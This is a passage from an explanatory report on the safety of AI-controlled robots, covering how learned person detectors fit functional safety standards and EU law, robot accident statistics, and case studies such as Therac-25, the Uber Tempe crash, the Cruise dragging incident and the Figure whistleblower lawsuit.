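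In the forklift example, NVIDIA's software forwards an event only if the combined cameras reach a high level of confidence. This reduces false alarms, but the system may also discard an uncertain sighting of a worker. The forklift's own sensors may be off at the time because the cameras had reported the area as empty. Even a weak sign of a person should switch the sensors on, while switching them off should require strong evidence that the area is empty. Developers can change this logic, and anyone using the design near people should do so.

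The example also shows that the same detector can be used in two ways. If it can only add stops to those of a certified scanner, it needs no safety rating, because missing a person leaves them as well protected as before. If it can switch the scanner off, or raise the speed limit because it classifies the object in the zone as a pallet, it needs the full rating of the function it overrides, because a miss removes protection that would otherwise have worked. The second use is where most of the commercial appeal lies, since robots would no longer slow down or stop for pallets unnecessarily.

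Agility Robotics faces this problem with Digit 5, which must detect people in time to step aside or sit down. The company says that a manufacturer using AI for safety must measure how well the model performs, including how well the system detects the model's failures, and must keep monitoring it in service, because surroundings change and performance may drift. Both principles are sensible, but Agility has not published a miss rate.

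NVIDIA's laboratory checks whether a customer has integrated the Halos parts correctly and issues an inspection certificate. The customer takes the certificate to a certification company such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which assesses the finished system. Customers save time because the laboratory has already assessed the common parts.

### How the standards classify AI

The older functional safety standards assume that engineers can specify what a program should do and then check the code against the specification. This doesn't work for a network that learned to recognise people from examples. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a first attempt to address this problem. It sorts AI by role, which it calls the "usage level".

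| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions | a person detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | part of a safety-related system, but can't make its decisions | a model that reports brake wear to maintenance staff |
| B1, B2 | a tool for developing the safety-related system | a language model that drafts a stopping rule for engineers to check |
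| C | outside the safety function, but can affect safety indirectly | a VLA whose errors make the speed limiter act more often |
| D | separated well enough to have no effect on safety | a model that reads out stock levels |

The document also sorts AI into three classes by how far engineers can assess it. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, which might include a small decision tree that a person can read. Class II needs more than those standards, but engineers can name the properties the system needs and find methods to achieve them, such as extra testing, monitoring and a second sensor. For Class III, no such methods are known. A model that only detects people could plausibly be Class II. A general model like ER 2, which can produce any text in response to any scene, is much closer to Class III.

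When a VLA runs at level C with a simple limiter below it, most of the safety case depends on the limiter. Moving a learned model to level A1 makes the safety case depend mostly on that model instead.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail. NVIDIA's laboratory uses it for Digit alongside IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, which do set requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, to which Agility contributes, is meant to supply requirements for AI. NVIDIA called it "upcoming" when launching Halos for Robotics. Until it is published, each certification company has to decide largely for itself how much evidence about a learned detector is enough.

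### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires independent assessment of safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and of machines with such systems built in. An independent body has to examine the design or the manufacturer's quality system, even if the manufacturer has followed every harmonised standard.

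Manufacturers typically train a detector in the laboratory and then freeze it, so it doesn't evolve after the sale. The rule's wording fits such products poorly, and one could argue that it covers only systems that keep learning. But a manufacturer who relied on that reading might have to withdraw the product if the authorities disagreed, so an independent examination is safer.

The Regulation also sets requirements for autonomous machines with self-evolving control systems. The control system must not take the machine outside its defined task and movement space. It must allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and that data must be kept for a year. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time. For the bench arm, the first requirement is a good reason for a fixed, rated limit on its workspace, because a learned policy can't guarantee that the arm will stay inside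 it.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including machinery law, and the product needs an independent assessment. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, automatic logging, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness, but the Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate for a person detector.

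Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A company that puts a learned person detector on the European market in 2027 will therefore have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation first, and may have to do so before TS 22440 is available as guidance.

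## What do accidents and field records show?

Accident records show what happened after robots started work, unlike the failure rates that manufacturers calculate beforehand. Nearly all of them concern conventional industrial robots that repeat programmed movements. They are still relevant to robots run by learned models because both kinds have much the same guards, stop buttons and maintenance work.

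### Deaths and injuries in official records

The main American study of deaths is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "laser guided" and "driverless", then read the description of each case. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power came into direct contact with the person.

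The total depends on how researchers search and what they count as a robot. According to EHS Today, NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne believes his search missed some cases because the census has no code for robots and many descriptions are brief.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in severe injury reports to the US agency OSHA. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) collected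 369 accidents from Korea.

| Study | Period | Count | Stationary / mobile robots | Maintenance or guarded area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 / 7 | 24 descriptions mention maintenance; 10 mention a cell, cage or curtain |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | 54 / 23 | – |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 / 64 (75 unknown) | 150 caged robots, 336 uncaged, 590 unknown |
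| Lee and colleagues | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | – | 43% maintenance; 11% installation or preparation |

Robot accidents appear much deadlier in OSHA's incident reports than in the Ohio claims, probably because OSHA investigates deaths far more consistently than minor injuries such as cut fingers. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports that a search of OSHA's incident reports for 1984 to 2013 found 37 robot accidents, 27 of them fatal. The 1,076 Ohio claims included one death.

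The Ohio total also includes injuries that a watchdog or an emergency stop could not have prevented. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a strained back from loading parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In 202 cases, the robot had no power.

Suresh and colleagues class three quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but many of these probably involved ordinary industrial arms with a worker nearby rather than the newer robots designed to work beside people. Their category covers applications such as welding and material handling, and the data start in 2001, when few of the newer robots existed.

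### Who gets hurt, and doing what

Maintenance appears in 24 of Layne's 41 cases. Seventeen of the 24 case descriptions give the type of work, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. These are short interruptions that a worker wants to finish quickly, not planned overhauls.

Lee and colleagues class 46% of the Korean accidents under normal operation, slightly more than under maintenance, but add that these mostly happened during abnormal tasks. Typical examples were removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, or checking whether products were in order. OSHA likewise notes that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, setup or adjustment.

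It is harder to establish whether the person was inside the guarded area. A cell, cage or light curtain appears in 10 of Layne's 41 case descriptions, but that doesn't prove the person was inside the guarded area. The other 31 descriptions may have left out a guard that was there. In Ohio, the robot was caged in 31% of the claims where reviewers could tell.

In one early case, a fence failed to protect a worker who knew the robot well. In July 1984, a hydraulic robot pinned a die-cast operator against a fixed "safety pole". *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that he had 15 years of experience and that many considered him among the most adept at working with the plant's two robots. CDC (1985) reported that nobody at the plant seemed to have recognised the pole as a crushing hazard, and that the protection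 was probably weaker against deliberate than accidental entry. CDC called this the first documented robot death in the United States, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm struck a worker at a car plant and kept working for half an hour before anyone found him.

Later deaths occurred when machines started unexpectedly. Layne describes a worker who died when an injection moulding machine began its next cycle while the worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. Another worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated. In a third case, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker. All three machines still had power. The remedy is lockout: the worker disconnects the energy supply and secures the switch with a personal padlock, so that neither a sensor nor a colleague can start the machine.

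Lockout matters at least as much with a learned policy. A conventional robot that stands still has usually finished its cycle or hit a fault, and an experienced worker can often tell which. The bench arm may be waiting for its VLA to compute the next chunk of actions, and will move as soon as the chunk arrives. A worker who reaches in to free a jammed screw can't tell by looking whether the arm is waiting for a chunk or has stopped for another reason.

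People can be injured while reaching for a safety device. In one Ohio claim, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous place, and want risk assessments to consider the operator's personal traits. Assessors should expect people to take shortcuts. But if a worker can enter a dangerous place while the robot is running, the guarding is also inadequate, since an interlocked gate would have stopped the robot when it opened. Classifying such an accident as human error can hide the fact that a safety layer was missing.

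### What the records leave out

A large share of accidents doesn't by itself mean a high risk per hour. If maintenance made up 5% of the time people spend within reach of robots, its 58.5% share of the deaths would make it about 27 times as dangerous per hour as everything else people do there. If it made up half of that time, it would be only 1.4 times as dangerous. None of the studies in the table measures those hours.

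Accident records also omit the accidents that a safety layer prevented. If a scanner stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous approaches and the other 10 lead to injuries, the records contain only the 10 failures. The US Air Force can count aircraft saved by automatic recovery, but a factory robot that stops for a person usually leaves at most a log entry, which nobody sends to a national database.

The trends over time have the same gap. Layne counted between seven and nine American deaths in each five- or six-year period, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, but the installation figures aren't specific to the United States. In Ohio, claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, which is reasonable, but the claims data don't show how many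 people worked near robots each year.

Injury databases also lack standard codes for robots and don't describe in detail how an incident happened, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. Only individual investigations can show whether a safety layer was missing, disabled or badly designed, and the most thorough of these concern other kinds of machines.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

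The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. This beam was roughly a hundred times as strong as the one used for electron treatment, and if it came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it reached the patient almost undiminished. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL relied on software in the Therac-25.

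In 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a radiotherapy machine entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The machine was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software failed to register the change. The machine fired the strong beam meant for X-rays with the turntable set for electrons, giving the patient an overdose. It then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", but the software classified the fault as minor, so the operator could continue by pressing a single key. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, and she pressed the key, giving him a second overdose.

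AECL had left the independent safety layer out of the Therac-25, and the remaining stop didn't latch, so operators could resume treatment by pressing a key. They did this routinely because they had grown used to frequent, harmless fault messages. A latched stop would have forced someone to find the cause before treatment could continue.

The older Therac-20's software contained the same error, which was discovered after the Texas accidents. On that machine, it blew fuses but harmed nobody, because the hardware interlocks kept the beam off. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 had left out programming errors. The company's eventual corrections included a hardware circuit to shut off the beam and an independent sensor for the turntable.

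### Uber: braking that waited

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it did not detect that she was crossing the car's path. It identified the danger only 1.2 s before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph.

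Uber had programmed the system to wait one second at that point. Earlier false alarms had made test cars brake hard, and the delay gave the software time to check the danger and the human driver time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow gently and sound a warning. The warning came 0.2 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The driver had been watching a video on her phone.

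The car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², the most that Uber allowed, would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph and the impact energy to a fifth. Uber's rule did not count a slower collision as a benefit, although speed largely determines whether a pedestrian survives.

The Volvo had another safety layer, its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB included these results in its findings, although they came from the manufacturer. The driver was the only remaining layer, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also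 criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and left Volvo's braking on.

### Cruise: the wrong fallback

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, reaching nearly 8 mph.

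The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence for a review that Cruise commissioned. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. It was no longer tracking the woman, who was under the car. The fallback manoeuvre worked as designed, but the software chose it based on wrong information about the collision.

More reliable brakes or a second computer running the same rule would have made no difference. The safer rule is for the car to stay stopped after any collision that may have involved a person, until a human has checked. Cruise made a similar change in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to update their software. Staying stopped leaves more cars blocking a lane, but other drivers can usually see a stationary car.

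The case also shows that companies' own reports can make field records incomplete. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal road safety agency and later paid penalties for the omission.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for Northern California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him for warning that its robots could seriously injure people.

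Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists the main allegations against Figure. In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people begin to feel pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee. Staff stood close to robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. Figure allegedly dropped certification of the emergency stop and removed another physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance. A summary by the law firm DDG adds that nobody from the safety team approved the removal, and that the company had no formal system to record incidents and near misses.

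Dropping a certification leaves the button without an outside assessment, though it may still work. That is a serious omission if the button is the main protection for people standing next to the robot. Gruendel had advised keeping a certified stop, according to DDG.

Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his allegations "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that it was dismissing him because of a change in business direction, a few weeks after he had received a favourable review and a pay rise. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that he is asking for a jury trial. Figure had not yet filed its response when Kalil described the complaint.

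The case is much weaker evidence than the three accident investigations, because it rests on one side's account and Gruendel stands to gain from winning. But some of the claims are specific enough to check. If the impact tests and written warnings exist, Figure will probably have to hand them over before a trial.

### How often do workers disable safeguards?

Uber's engineers switched off a safeguard that got in the way of their work, and factory workers do the same. In 2006, the association of German accident insurers, now part of DGUV, published a survey of the metalworking industry. It estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on machines, permanently or from time to time, and linked about a quarter of accidents on such machines to bypassing.

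These figures are estimates by people in the industry, not inspection results, and respondents may not know about every taped-down switch or may prefer not to mention it. They also cover metalworking machines in general, so the share for robots could be higher or lower. Even if the true figure were half as large, bypassing would still be too common for a designer to dismiss as the act of a few reckless people.

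Workers bypass guards mainly to get the work done. They do so most readily while setting up a machine or clearing faults, when they need to see the process up close or move the machine with the gate open and the manufacturer has provided no convenient mode for this. These same tasks recur in the accident records. Bypassing a guard also saves time. If clearing a jam properly takes 3 minutes, including stopping the robot, opening the gate, resetting and restarting, and reaching past a bypassed gate takes 20 seconds, the bypass saves about 27 minutes in a shift with ten jams.

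False alarms give people more reason to disable a safety device, as the developers of the F-16's automatic recovery system feared. If a person detector stops the bench arm every time a trolley passes, a worker may unplug the detector and lose its protection.

### Humanoid incidents in 2025 and 2026

Several alarming incidents involving humanoid robots have been filmed, but few have been investigated. At a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, a humanoid lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. The organisers attributed this to a robot failure but did not explain it further.

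The cause is clearer in a case from July 2025, when a Unitree H1 belonging to the American robot-fighting company REK thrashed while hanging from a stand. REK's founder said that the team had run a whole-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a policy normally balances the robot by pushing its feet against the floor. In the air, its corrections have no effect, so it may keep making larger ones. A limit on joint speed would have made the thrashing less violent. Cutting the power would also have been safe, because the stand would have kept the robot from falling.

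Two more incidents had gone viral by mid-2026, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. One humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The report gives no cause for either incident and doesn't mention whether anyone used an emergency stop.

At another demonstration in China, a humanoid robot kicked at the engineer who was operating it by remote control. He stepped aside, but seconds later a second kick knocked the controller out of his hands, according to Khaama Press, which relied on Fox News and social media videos. He picked up the controller and regained control of the robot. No injuries were reported, and neither the developers nor the authorities had announced a cause.

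If the handset was the operator's only way to stop the robot, he had no way to stop it while the handset lay on the floor. An enabling switch would have triggered as soon as he lost his grip, though cutting the power might then have dropped the robot on him. The simplest improvement is for the operator to stand beyond the reach of a kick or fall, where he can keep hold of the handset and has time to use it. The same distance would protect an audience, and a barrier enforces it better than a line on the floor, particularly with children.

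Humanoid makers told the Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one of their robots. None of the incidents above contradicts this. But it is weak evidence of safety, because few humanoids have worked near people and some of those in regular use, such as Digit, work behind barriers. Even a million working hours without a serious injury would be compatible with a true rate of three per million hours. The makers also benefit from reporting no serious injuries, and a company that keeps no formal incident records, as Gruendel alleges of Figure, may not know whether its robots have injured anyone.

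### Which patterns hold up?

The best-supported pattern is that robots injure people who have come close to deal with a problem. American deaths, Korean accidents and OSHA's guidance all support this, even though the researchers used different records and definitions. How much more dangerous this work is per hour remains unknown. For the bench arm, this pattern makes a proper lockout and a deliberate restart as important as a faster watchdog.

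There is also good evidence that removing an independent layer can turn a survivable software fault into a fatal one. The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but its interlocks prevented harm. Volvo's simulations suggest that the disabled braking system would probably have saved Herzberg. The Toyota software case fits less well, because the cause of that crash remains in dispute. These are all famous accidents, so they don't show how often removing a layer leads to harm, and nobody has made a similar study of machines whose makers removed one without consequences.

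Engineers and workers both tend to weaken safeguards that interrupt them too often. Uber's one-second delay is evidence of this among engineers, and the German survey is evidence of it among workers, though the survey's percentages are rough. Keeping false stops rare therefore helps protect people, as well as being more convenient.

There is less evidence on badly chosen fallbacks. Cruise's manoeuvre and Digit's falls after lost communication show that an automatic response to a fault can create a new danger, but two examples are too few to tell how common this is.

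The official records contain almost nothing about learned policies. The databases end between 2013 and 2022, before many VLAs were used outside the laboratory, and they have no field for the type of controller. To separate a policy's mistakes from failures of the layers beneath it, a future study would need robots to record each command, each limit that changed it and each stop, including stops that involved no injury.
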